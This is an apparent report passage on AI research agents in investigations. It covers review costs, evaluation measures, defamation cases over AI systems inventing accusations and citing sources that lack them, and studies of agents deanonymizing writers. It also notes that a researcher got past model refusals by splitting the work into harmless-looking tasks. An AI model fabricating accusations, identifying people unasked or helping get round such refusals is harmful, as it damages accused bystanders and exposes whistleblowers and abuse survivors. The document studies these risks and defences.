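Careful checking also takes time. If a reviewer needs 12 minutes to open and read the source for each claim and compare the two, 40 claims take eight hours, compared with perhaps 20 minutes for the agent's work. Checking can still be quicker than investigating when an answer is easy to confirm, as with the video game in the BrowseComp example. For Tarn Quay, the reviewer would have to call the reporter, read the loan file and write to the developer, which is most of what an investigator would have done without the agent. Organisations under pressure to save money will favour a quick read, because there is no reason to buy the agent if reviewing its work takes as long as the investigation.

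Even good review may not reduce the total harm. Suppose a team used to investigate 20 companies a year and named the wrong owner in 5% of cases, or one a year. With an agent, it investigates 400 companies a year. The agent names the wrong owner for 20% of them, or 80 companies, and reviewers catch 90% of those mistakes. The error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but the team now names the wrong owner for eight companies a year instead of one. If tired reviewers catch only 70% of the mistakes, that number rises to 24.

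Defenders can reply that an agent can safely supply *leads* (reasons to look into something) rather than a draft for publication, as long as people establish the *findings* (claims they are prepared to defend to the person concerned). For example, "The developer may control Tarn Quay, see the loan file" is a lead. It becomes a finding only after somebody has read the file, ruled out a namesake and considered the developer's answer.

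Newsrooms already use AI successfully in this way. CNTI describes how the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used machine learning to search over 100,000 documents from regulators and pick out about 6,000 in which a doctor had probably committed sexual misconduct. A wrongly selected document wasted only some of a reporter's time, provided that nobody accused the doctor based on the selection alone. Reporters could therefore tolerate many more false alarms than they could in a published article. BuzzFeed News used a model to find flights that circled repeatedly over one place, which revealed the extent of covert aerial surveillance.

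This is a good reply, but it holds only if people treat leads as unverified. A reviewer who receives the developer's name first may spend the day looking for confirmation. A reporter who phones the developer's business partners to check a false lead spreads the suspicion to each of them. Other people may act on a lead without realising that nobody has checked it, as when a colleague finds the developer's name in the bank's file and refuses a loan. The harm then occurs without anyone publishing anything, and passing on an accusation can have consequences under defamation law even when done privately.

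An organisation can reduce these risks by keeping leads in a separate system that only investigators can open, noting what evidence each lead lacks, and deleting any lead that nobody confirms within a fixed period. The investigator should read the saved documents and form a view before reading the agent's conclusion. The number of leads also has to match the time available to check them. If three investigators can properly check 60 companies a year, most of 400 leads will sit unused or get a superficial review.

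Given these limits, agents are useful for finding documents and suggesting where to look. The case for letting them write accusations that a person then approves is much weaker, because the reviewer has to notice the kind of mistake that fluent text hides.

### Turning the standards into measurements

Newsroom rules rarely specify how to measure whether a method works. Online Journalism Blog's *Are newsroom guidelines fit for purpose when it comes to data journalism?* (2026) reports on research into news organisations' guidelines, which mention truth and facts 69 times, surveys and polls three times, and analysis or statistics twice. Anyone testing agents against journalistic standards therefore has to devise the measurements. The table lists one or two possible measurements for each step, using saved archives of solved cases like those in the bank's test.

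| Standard | What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Share of opened pages with a readable copy, address, time and hash | A program inspects the saved files |
| Tracing and original sources | Share of decisive claims that the agent traces to the earliest available source | Investigators trace the same claims separately |
| Two-source rule | Share of claims presented as corroborated that really have two independent sources | Evaluators add copies of one article to some archives |
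| Source grading | Agreement with experienced investigators, compared with their agreement with each other | Two investigators grade the same sources without seeing the agent's grades |
| Contrary evidence | Share of planted contrary documents that the report mentions and weighs | Evaluators add a contract of sale to half of the archives |
| Line-by-line accuracy | Errors per 100 statements, including uncited ones and false implications | A fact-checker goes through a random sample of reports |
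| Right of reply | Share of allegations included in the draft letter, and number of people contacted without approval | A person compares the letter with the report and reads the agent's log |
| Editor's decision | Share of unconfirmed names that the agent presents as findings | Evaluators remove the decisive documents from some archives |

Some of these measures need a comparison group. If evaluators add a contract of sale to 50 of 100 archives, an agent that mentions a sale in all 100 reports would appear to have found every contract. Its reports on the other 50 archives show that it mentions sales regardless of the evidence. Evaluators also need archives in which two independent sources support the same claim, because otherwise an agent that never calls anything corroborated would make no errors about corroboration.

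As with rubrics, evaluators shouldn't combine the results into a single average. They could set separate maximum rates for false accusations and for contacting people without permission, since even one instance could do serious harm. A missing hash is much less serious, so scoring it on a scale would be enough.

The reviewers need testing too, because the case for using agents depends on them. An organisation could secretly plant errors in some of the reports its staff review, then record what share they catch and how long they spend on each claim. Some of the errors should be citations to pages that are on the right topic but don't support the claim, because a reviewer who only skims the links will miss those. Testing the same reviewers at the start and end of a busy week would show whether they tire. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before a report goes any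 further.

The most informative test would compare investigators who use an agent with investigators who don't. The organisation could randomly assign 200 solved cases between the two groups, hide the answers from both, and count the right names, the wrong names that pass review and the hours people spend. If the investigators with the agent take half as long per case but make mistakes at the same rate, and they use the saved time to handle twice as many cases, they will wrongly accuse twice as many people.

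## Legal responsibility for false accusations made by AI

Suppose the bank's file leaks and a newspaper prints the agent's claim that the property developer launders money through Tarn Quay. If the claim is false, the developer can sue for defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. A court would then have to decide who should have taken care and how much care was enough.

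### What the developer would have to show

The details vary by country and US state, but a defamation claim usually depends on a false statement of fact, publication, fault and harm.

"The developer launders money" is a statement of fact, while "the developer has no taste" is an opinion, which can't be false. Adding "reportedly" to an accusation rarely prevents liability, because the law generally treats someone who repeats an accusation like someone who makes it. In the US, a person suing over a statement on a matter of public concern generally has to prove that it is false. In England, the publisher has to prove that the statement is true, which is hard if the only evidence is an agent's report.

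*Publication* means communicating the statement to anyone other than the person it is about. One reader can be enough, so a bank employee who emails the accusation to a colleague has published it. The law does protect some private warnings made in good faith. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answer to its own user counts as publication, and OpenAI has argued that it doesn't.

Many US states presume harm if a statement accuses someone of a serious crime. English law requires the person suing to show serious harm to their reputation, and a business must also show serious financial loss.

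In the US, the level of fault that someone suing for defamation must prove depends on who they are. Private people have to show at least *negligence*, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. Public figures have to prove *actual malice*, which Judge Adams explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) as making a statement while knowing that it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is. Despite its name, actual malice doesn't require ill will. Publishing a story despite serious doubts about its truth is reckless, but carelessness alone isn't.

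An editor who prints the agent's claim without opening its citations has therefore probably been negligent. If the developer were a famous politician, the editor might win the case, unless a colleague had pointed out the last paragraph of the local article, which reports that the developer sold the company.

English law also gives publishers a defence under the Defamation Act 2013, even for a false statement, if the statement was on a matter of public interest and the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Judges consider how the publisher checked its sources and whether it asked the person accused for a response, so offering a right of reply can help its defence. A newspaper could make a good case if it had read the loan file and written to the developer, but it would struggle to show that its belief was reasonable if it had just pasted in the agent's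 report.

Records of an agent's errors could help either side in a lawsuit. They show that an organisation tested its agent, but if the tests found one wrong name in every six cases, the developer's lawyers will ask why anyone printed a name without checking it. This might tempt organisations not to test, although a court could treat that as negligent too.

### A reader who didn't believe the answer

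The most complete US ruling so far is *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and asked for a summary. According to AEI, a US think tank, ChatGPT warned that it couldn't open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation filed the suit. It still produced a summary, which said that Mark Walters, a radio host, was "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. The real lawsuit made no such accusation, and Walters wasn't a party to it. Riehl was suspicious and confirmed within 90 minutes that the answer was false.

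In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The law firm Haynes Boone describes three separate grounds:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings and contradictions, and Riehl didn't believe it.
2. Walters couldn't show fault. He had no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and as a public figure he also needed to prove actual malice.
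3. Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him.

Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent things. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, in which anyone who operated a language model would be liable for every mistake it made, no matter how careful they were.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case too weak to offer much guidance. He points out that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is little left to sue over. The judge also relied on evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing invented content, but Goldman objects that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard itself. The law firm Haynes Boone adds that the ruling doesn't address cases where many people receive the answer, a reader believes it, or the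 company already knows about the error.

Still, of all the lawsuits so far, this one most resembles a dispute over a research agent, because one user received one private answer. If the compliance officer had believed the agent's report and closed the developer's account, the developer could show harm and point to a reader who took the report seriously, but would still need evidence of what a careful AI company would have done differently. Such a company might, for example, have automatically checked that the cited page contains the accusation. Model judges can already do this, though imperfectly, and no court has yet decided whether a careful company must do it.

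### Accusations that the cited pages don't contain

Several lawsuits concern Google's AI Overviews, which often cite web pages. The solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in Minnesota in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. According to the complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Google cited numerous sources, but none contained the accusation. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google had shown, even though Wolf River's chief executive had explained that it was false.

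According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, this claim is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River apparently isn't a public figure and has evidence of lost business. No court has yet ruled on whether Google defamed Wolf River. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge found that it had missed the 30-day deadline and sent the case back to state court.

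A Munich court has gone further, in a case about a search made in January 2026 for a German publisher's name and the word *Betrugsmasche* ("fraud scheme"). PPC Land reports that the Overview began by confirming that the publisher was known for disreputable practices, then described subscription traps and invoices for services such as directory listings, sent after phone calls that never took place. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* explains that the system had confused the publisher and a subsidiary with other companies suspected of fraud. Some of the connections it claimed to those companies appeared on none of the cited pages.

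On 28 May 2026, the court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the Overview as Google's own statement, because the system had combined material from several pages into a new answer and only Google controls how it does so. The judges also saw a gap in the law if Google were not responsible, because the publishers could not sue the cited websites, which had never made the accusation.

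The Munich ruling is a preliminary one by a regional court, and it awards no compensation. Google disputes it (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026) and can appeal. In an earlier case, a Frankfurt court refused an injunction because it found that the Overview, read in full, wasn't false, but it accepted that Google could in principle be liable for false Overviews.

The Munich court's reasoning is more relevant to research agents than the fine. An agent also makes a new claim when it invents the developer's majority stake and cites an article that never mentions it. But a German court might treat a report ordered by one customer differently from a summary that Google shows to anyone who searches.

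### Complaints that didn't stop the errors

It is hard to prove that an AI company knew about a false statement when nobody there had read it, but a complaint can make the company aware of it. Robby Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, alleges that Google's AI systems produced 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including that he had assaulted several women and had a criminal record. He also alleges that the systems made up sources for these statements. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

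Starbuck says that Google's legal department received two written warnings before the first of the 22 statements. In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss his lawsuit. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether the person suing could possibly win, so the ruling did not find that Google had defamed him. Adams reasoned that invented sources could be evidence of actual malice, and that the warnings could be too, if they described the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, and those people could have acted but didn't.

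Google relied on the Walters ruling and its own disclaimers. Adams replied that the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas she did not yet have evidence of which disclaimer users saw. Delaware law also doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement, so one of OpenAI's successful arguments would not work there.

James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google in a similar case in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that an AI Overview allegedly said in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", though the Wikipedia article didn't say so. Keene says he complained that month and Google apologised privately for an unknown error. His amended complaint of October 2026 alleges that an Overview repeated the claim in June 2026 and that false statements continued into September.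 A judge had let part of the lawsuit proceed in September. Google has not yet answered the new complaint.

In Munich, the publishers sent Google a formal warning on 2 February 2026, but a search eight days later produced much the same answer. Deleting one false answer may not be enough, because the system can generate a similar one the next time somebody asks.

### The AI company, the user or the publisher

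If the newspaper prints the false accusation against the developer, three organisations could each have prevented the harm.

| Organisation | What it could have done | What it might argue |
|---|---|---|
| The company that built the agent | Checked whether the cited page contained the accusation | It warned users, and nobody there knew of this claim |
| The bank that ran the agent | Asked a neutral question and kept the unchecked report private | It shared a suspicion only with people who needed to know |
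| The newspaper that printed the name | Read the sources and contacted the developer | It took as much care as a reasonable newspaper would |

AI companies argue that users should check what they read. In its terms, as AEI quotes them, OpenAI tells users not to treat its output as "a sole source of truth", and Google argued in Keene's case that Overviews are a starting point for research. That is reasonable to ask of a journalist like Riehl, but it is a less convincing answer to the person accused, who never agreed to the terms and can't make anyone else check. A general warning also doesn't help readers identify which of a report's 40 claims is false. The Munich court rejected Google's reliance on its AI label and its links because an Overview looks like a complete answer, so casual readers have no reason to open the sources.

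The companies' second argument is that they did not intend to harm anyone. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn stressed that Walters had no evidence that OpenAI knew the answer would be false or recklessly disregarded that risk. This is a good defence against actual malice, at least until someone tells the company about the false answer. It is weaker against negligence, which depends on what the company should have done. A private person like the property developer would only have to prove negligence, although Walters failed to prove even that.

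Google also argued in Munich that it had only collected other people's information. US law has a similar protection, Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why Section 230 doesn't protect content that an AI system generates. Google didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case.

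The bank's responsibility depends on what it asked and what it did with the answer. The Munich search included the word for a fraud scheme, but Google's own autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the publishers' names, and people with an honest worry about a company often ask this way. Whoever typed the search therefore has some excuse, even if the wording arguably invited the accusation. A bank that runs hundreds of investigations has less excuse, because it can write its questions carefully and test how leading questions affect the answers.

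A newspaper that publishes an AI agent's false accusation has the weakest excuse of anyone involved. It made the accusation public and had the last chance to stop it, so it should not be able to escape responsibility by blaming the agent. Haynes Boone imagine a reporter who asks an AI about a college football player. The AI wrongly attributes to him the arrest of another player with the same name, and the reporter prints this without checking it. The player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company. A court could find more than one of them at fault for the same false statement. Haynes Boone advise news organisations to check AI output as they would information from any other source until the law is settled.

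The case for holding the AI company responsible is much stronger when its system publishes directly to the public, as AI Overviews does, rather than through a newspaper. If the company were not responsible, a false accusation could reach thousands of people with nobody answerable for it.

### Why lawsuits don't give an error rate

In *Walters*, *Starbuck* and the Munich case, nobody seriously disputes that an AI system made false accusations, so the cases confirm that such errors happen outside tests. They don't show how often, because nobody counted the correct answers.

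Suppose a search summary tool falsely accuses 2,000 people in two billion answers, or one per million answers, while a research agent falsely accuses 2,000 people in 20,000 reports, or one per ten reports. If one in a thousand of those people sues, each product leads to two lawsuits, even though the agent's error rate is 100,000 times as high. In practice, the agent might lead to no lawsuits, because the people it accuses never see the reports.

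Starbuck's complaint alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's AI itself. Adams accepted the figure only as possible, and noted that Starbuck may find it hard to prove later who received the statements. An evaluator should give the figure no weight without records from Google.

Many disputes also end before a court decides them. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million over an Overview that allegedly listed him as a sex offender with several convictions. He dropped the lawsuit in July 2026, as Powless reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft after Bing confused him with a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle, and a court sent the dispute to private arbitration. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five disputes,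 describes how ChatGPT called Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, a convicted briber when he had in fact exposed the bribery. Hood dropped his plan to sue, mainly because of the cost.

None of the five disputes in that review had led to an award of damages by 15 November 2026. One ended in a private settlement, one never reached court and two were still going on, so the lack of awards doesn't show that the errors were harmless. The people who sue are also unusual because they discovered the error, could link it to an AI system, and had the money or public profile to take on a large company. Someone who loses a bank account because of an agent's private report may never learn that an agent was involved.

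## Investigating agents and deanonymization

The developer in the Tarn Quay example could also use a research agent. Suppose a former accountant who paid the company's bills on the developer's orders describes the arrangement on a forum under a pseudonym. The developer could give an agent the posts and ask who wrote them, much as the compliance officer gave an agent the company's records and asked who controlled the company.

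*Deanonymization*, or re-identification, means linking anonymous or pseudonymous writing to a real person. It takes the same skill as finding a hidden owner. In both cases, the agent gathers scattered details that reveal little separately and looks for one person who fits them all. A few details can be enough. If four independent details each fit one person in 100, all four together fit, on average, fewer than one person in a country of 60 million. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research that found that postcode, date of birth and sex single out 87% of people in the United States.

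An agent may identify someone without being asked. According to Wen and Li's summary, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen during ordinary analysis. A bank that asks for a summary of an anonymous complaint about Tarn Quay might therefore get one that names the accountant.

### Hiding known identities to create a test

Nobody can score an agent on people who are truly anonymous, because nobody knows who they are. For the test behind the base-rate calculation, Lermen and colleagues therefore took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and hid their identities. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal links, but kept broader details such as interests. From these summaries, the agent correctly identified 67% of the users with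 a precision of 90%, for $1 to $4 per person.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the test profiles were much easier to identify than those of most people who write anonymously. Somebody who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page has no reason to be vague about their work in their posts. The accountant would probably be more careful and might change a few details on purpose.

A second experiment found that accounts were easier to match when users had shared more. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discuss films and split each user's posts into two artificial accounts, one for the largest film forum and one for several smaller ones. A matching system then tried to pair the accounts using what the users had written about films. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of users who had mentioned a single film in both accounts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

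An investigator can also start from a known person and look for their secret account. Lermen and colleagues' system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 from Hacker News. It found the right account for 45% of the profiles at 99% precision. An older statistical method found 0.1%, because it needs information in fixed categories, while a language model can work from ordinary sentences. This test, too, used people who had linked the two accounts themselves.

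### Interviews with real people and invented ones

In December 2025, Anthropic published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after redacting some details. Within a day, a researcher had matched some of the interviews to published work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes an attempt to identify the 24 scientists who discussed a publication. An agent found the right publication for six of them, and each took about four minutes and cost under $0.50. A match to a paper with five authors leaves five candidates, but some of the matches were dissertations, which have only one author.

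Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11. The researchers checked the names by hand and accepted nine, though only the interviewees could confirm them. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted the named person's academic profile.

These shares look less alarming when they include everyone in the collection. Wen and Li ran a similar search on all 1,250 interviews and kept a name only if it came up again in repeated runs, which left 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number could be higher, because a person the agent finds in only one of four runs doesn't count. It could also be lower, because the agent can return the same wrong name every time.

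Being identified could still harm those 43 people. Li notes that some scientists criticised their colleagues, doubted their own technical skills, or described uses of AI that their employer or a journal might not allow. Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the transcripts and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication and had received advice not to share identifying details. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the description of the dataset but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. The risk may also grow, since some participants described papers that were unfinished or under review, and an agent could match those descriptions to the papers once they are published.

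Wen and Li needed interviews with known speakers to measure how often agents are right. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. A model invented an interview about AI for each person, using those public facts. Reviewers then removed direct identifiers, including all names of people. Thirty people shown a mixture of real and invented interviews classified 49.3% correctly, no better than guessing. The agents couldn't see search results from the Reddit forum.

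Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning setting and search access. The five strongest each identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the speakers. An interview counted as identified if any of the names an agent gave was right, so these figures don't measure how often a given name was right. For six combinations, 18% to 45% of all names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence.

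The same filter fails with other models. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash lost access to search, the share of its names with a high-confidence label rose from 15% to 60%, while the accuracy of those it marked "very high" fell from 99% to 55%. An employer who relied on that label to find a whistleblower would then accuse the wrong person almost half the time.

Occupation also made a large difference. On average, agents correctly named 51% of professors with high confidence, but only 6% of actors. Universities list their staff, and publications tie a professor to a narrow subject, whereas an actor shares each film credit with a whole cast. Journalists, filmmakers and company founders made up 350 of the 822 people, and everyone in the test had chosen to be public. Wen and Li warn against treating the results as an estimate of the risk for the general population.

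### Naming an author from a single text

Three of the models in Wen and Li's test identified 15% to 28% of the speakers without searching, relying on what they had learned in training. A model might therefore be able to recognise a writer from the text alone.

The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the likeliest author of 125 words from an unpublished column. It also recognised her as the author of a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier, but it needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that the writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, which is weaker evidence because the model may have seen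 the book in training.

The same test failed on Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. The model named other members of their circle instead, including Piper. When one reader tried to repeat the experiment, the model at first named other writers. The reader then realised that their saved settings listed those writers as favourites. Others who tried it on their own writing had mixed results, and in some of the successes the topic was an obvious clue.

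These reports are anecdotes about people with a large published record. The writers picked the texts themselves, and those who got a startling answer had more reason to write about it. The reports show that a model can sometimes recognise a well-known author, but not how often.

In December, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested whether models could name the writer of a single text without search or a list of candidates (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, 2026). The largest set contained 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. One researcher, who had helped run the conference, did this part alone so that the others never saw the reviews.

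Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. When it was given a list of 3,672 possible reviewers, its accuracy on 2,000 of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. A username alone doesn't identify a person, but it leads to everything else the user has written under it.

Success depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, 13% for users with up to 50 posts and 2% for users with none. Among short-story writers, it named everyone whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on a review site, but only 4% of those without a page there. The forum posts would probably not reveal the accountant's name this way if the accountant has never published anything, but they might if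 the accountant has written a professional blog for ten years.

The models identify writers partly by content, not only by style. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17% of other reviews. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a few keywords for each of 34 recent research papers and asked who works on the topic. It named an author of 12% of the papers, compared with 76% when it had the full text.

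Running the model several times filters out some wrong names, but not all. On a sample of Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same name in all five runs for 32.6% of comments and was right in all five for 25%, so a name that came up every time was right about 77% of the time. The model's stated confidence was a better filter. Answers with a confidence of 25% or more were right 87% of the time, and only 0.3% of all answers gave a wrong name with a confidence of at least 80%.

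### Masking, rewriting and privacy instructions

People who publish interviews or chat records usually use software to remove names and other obvious identifiers. Wen and Li tested this and other defences on 143 of their invented interviews, each of which at least one configuration had already identified. The table shows the average results for 12 configurations.

| Defence | Share of characters changed | Speakers identified |
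|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Software masks names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same, followed by paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A trained model redacts the passages most likely to identify the speaker | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| A model replaces identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| The agent has instructions not to identify anyone | 0% | 21.6% |

After masking, the model Kimi K3 still identified 85.3% of the speakers, as many as all the configurations combined. Masking software looks for categories such as names and places, but a job, a project and a period of years can together identify someone without containing any of them. False details protected speakers better, although some models noticed the contradictions, assumed they were transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make the interview less useful to anyone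 who wants to learn from it.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to protect the speaker while keeping more of the content. Their system, AURA, marks passages that could help an agent identify the speaker, writes several replacements for each, and chooses the one that reveals the least. They tested it on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an agent had matched to a person. The next table shows the lowest and highest counts across three attacking models and, for some methods, several versions of the method.

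| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Useful detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking software | 26–40 | 96% |
| One request to a model to rewrite the text | 11–33 | 87–97% |
| AURA, with the identifying details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word changes with a mathematical guarantee, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

"Useful detail" means facts about a participant's background combined with what the participant said. Researchers need this combination to compare, for example, how nurses and engineers use AI. AURA loses about a quarter of this detail, which may be acceptable for a public dataset but not for evidence in a court case, where the exact words matter.

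AURA has no mathematical guarantee, and the sample is so small that even 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The attacking models were also weaker than the best ones of late 2026. A publisher can't take the text back once people have downloaded it, so a rewrite has to withstand future models too.

Rewriting can also hide someone's style. When Desai and colleagues had a model paraphrase texts to make the author harder to recognise, accuracy fell, but familiar authors remained easier to identify than others. Removing the account name from chatbot conversations doesn't make them anonymous either. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) compared anonymous conversations with users' earlier ones. They linked at least one conversation to the right user for about 50% to 75% of people in a set of coding sessions and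 up to about 10% in a set of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. At the setting that produced these results, the method also wrongly matched 10% of people who weren't among the known users to someone who was.

Privacy instructions had the largest effect in Wen and Li's test, but they reduced how often agents gave the speaker's name more than how often agents found it. Agents retrieved pages containing the name in 77% of runs without the instruction and in 44% with it. In the runs where the agent named nobody, it had already retrieved the name 37% of the time, and 58% of the time it still described the person's job, employer or field in detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the right name but retrieved it for 62% of the interviews. Anyone who can open the search log may therefore find the name that the answer leaves out.

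The models also differed widely in whether they followed the instruction. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, named nobody in 143 interviews, while Llama 4 Maverick named somebody in 139. An instruction also doesn't help if the person in charge of the agent, like the developer looking for the accountant, doesn't want it there.

### Harm from right names and from wrong ones

If the agent names the wrong former employee, that person may lose a job or face a lawsuit over posts they never wrote. The accountant suffers the harm instead if the agent correctly names them. Lermen and colleagues list activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers among those who depend on anonymity. A correct identification puts an abuse survivor in danger if it leads a former partner to their new account.

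Greater accuracy reduces only the harm from naming the wrong people. Correctly identifying anonymous writers can still harm those who have good reasons to stay hidden.

| Result | Older agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right name | 240 | 490 |
| Wrong name | 60 | 10 |
| No name | 700 | 500 |
| **Precision** | **80%** | **98%** |

The better agent accuses 50 fewer bystanders and exposes 250 more of the writers. If a wrong name counts as one unit of harm and a right name as *h*, the totals are 240*h* + 60 for the older agent and 490*h* + 10 for the better one. The better agent therefore does more harm if exposing a writer is more than a fifth as bad as accusing a bystander (*h* > 0.2). The older agent could also become more precise by giving fewer doubtful names. This would protect bystanders, but the 240 writers it names correctly would be no safer.

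Accuracy can also make each correct identification more harmful. If a name has a 50% chance of being right, the developer might hesitate to sue or threaten anyone, which gives the accountant some protection. With a reliable "very high" label, the developer can act at once. Even a wrong answer can bring an investigator close to the target, as when the model in Piper's test named friends from the same group chat.

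The rule for when to name someone applies only if a correct name brings a benefit, *B*. Naming a whistleblower or an abuse survivor harms them, so *B* is negative. The expected value *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* is then negative even when the agent is certain, and no amount of evidence justifies giving the name.

Evaluators of ordinary investigations reward an agent for abstaining when the evidence is weak. For cases like the accountant's, they also need to know whether it refrains from identifying someone even when the evidence is strong. The bank could add archives to its test in which a confidential source is easy to identify, ask only about the company, and count how often the source's name appears in the report or the search log. It should keep this count separate from the agent's recall so that exposing a source doesn't count as a successful finding.

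### The dual-use argument

A technology is *dual-use* if the same ability serves both helpful and harmful purposes. For research agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. To investigate people and companies well, an agent has to connect scattered public details to one person.
2. An agent that can do this can also identify people who write anonymously.
3. Agents make identification cheap enough for people to try it on targets they would never have paid an investigator to find.
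4. Many of those targets have good reasons to stay anonymous, and exposure would seriously harm them.
5. No safeguard reliably permits the useful investigations and prevents the harmful ones.
6. Making agents better investigators therefore puts more anonymous people at risk.

The first two premises are well supported, but they don't cover everything that makes an agent a good investigator. Citing the right page, recognising copied articles and admitting when the evidence is weak all make a report on Tarn Quay more reliable, but do little to help unmask the accountant. AI companies can improve these skills without adding to the risk.

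One objection to the fourth premise is that exposing anonymous people can serve the public. Fraudsters, blackmailers and people who send death threats also hide behind invented names, and so does whoever secretly controls Tarn Quay. A rule against agents identifying anyone would protect them as well as the accountant. The objection is right about these cases, so a blanket ban is not an easy answer.

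It doesn't show that the benefits outweigh the harm, though. Wrongdoers who expect an investigation have a strong reason to cover their tracks, while the high success rates in the tests were for people who weren't hiding. Deanonymization may therefore work best on ordinary people who were a little careless. An agent also has trouble telling the two kinds of request apart, because the developer can describe the accountant as a blackmailer. People disagree, too, about who deserves to be exposed. Piper points out that for most of American history gay people could hardly have written openly about their lives, and accepts a good deal of hateful anonymous posting in order to protect people in that position.

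A better approach is to look at what the hidden person has done and what they owe to others. A company's owner uses the law to hold property and may be legally required to disclose their role to the bank, while the accountant has no such duty to the developer. An agent can't verify these facts from a request, but a bank can account for them in its rules, for example by allowing the agent to look for owners and directors but not for people who wrote complaints.

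AI companies can restrict the use of research agents to a degree, and defenders of the agents can raise this against the fifth premise. When Desai and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's coding tool, it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with only 14 through the API. Anthropic's product choices evidently affect how often the model refuses, but even through the coding tool it answered about three-quarters of the requests.

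Other evidence suggests that refusals won't stop a determined person. Li got around the safeguards by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can detect this, because summarising a profile or searching for a publication is usually innocent. Two of the five strongest configurations in Wen and Li's test used models that anyone can download and run, so no company can monitor how they're used. Forums can help by limiting bulk downloads of their users' posts. Such measures make mass identification slower and more expensive, which is worthwhile even if they can't protect a person targeted by someone with a grudge.

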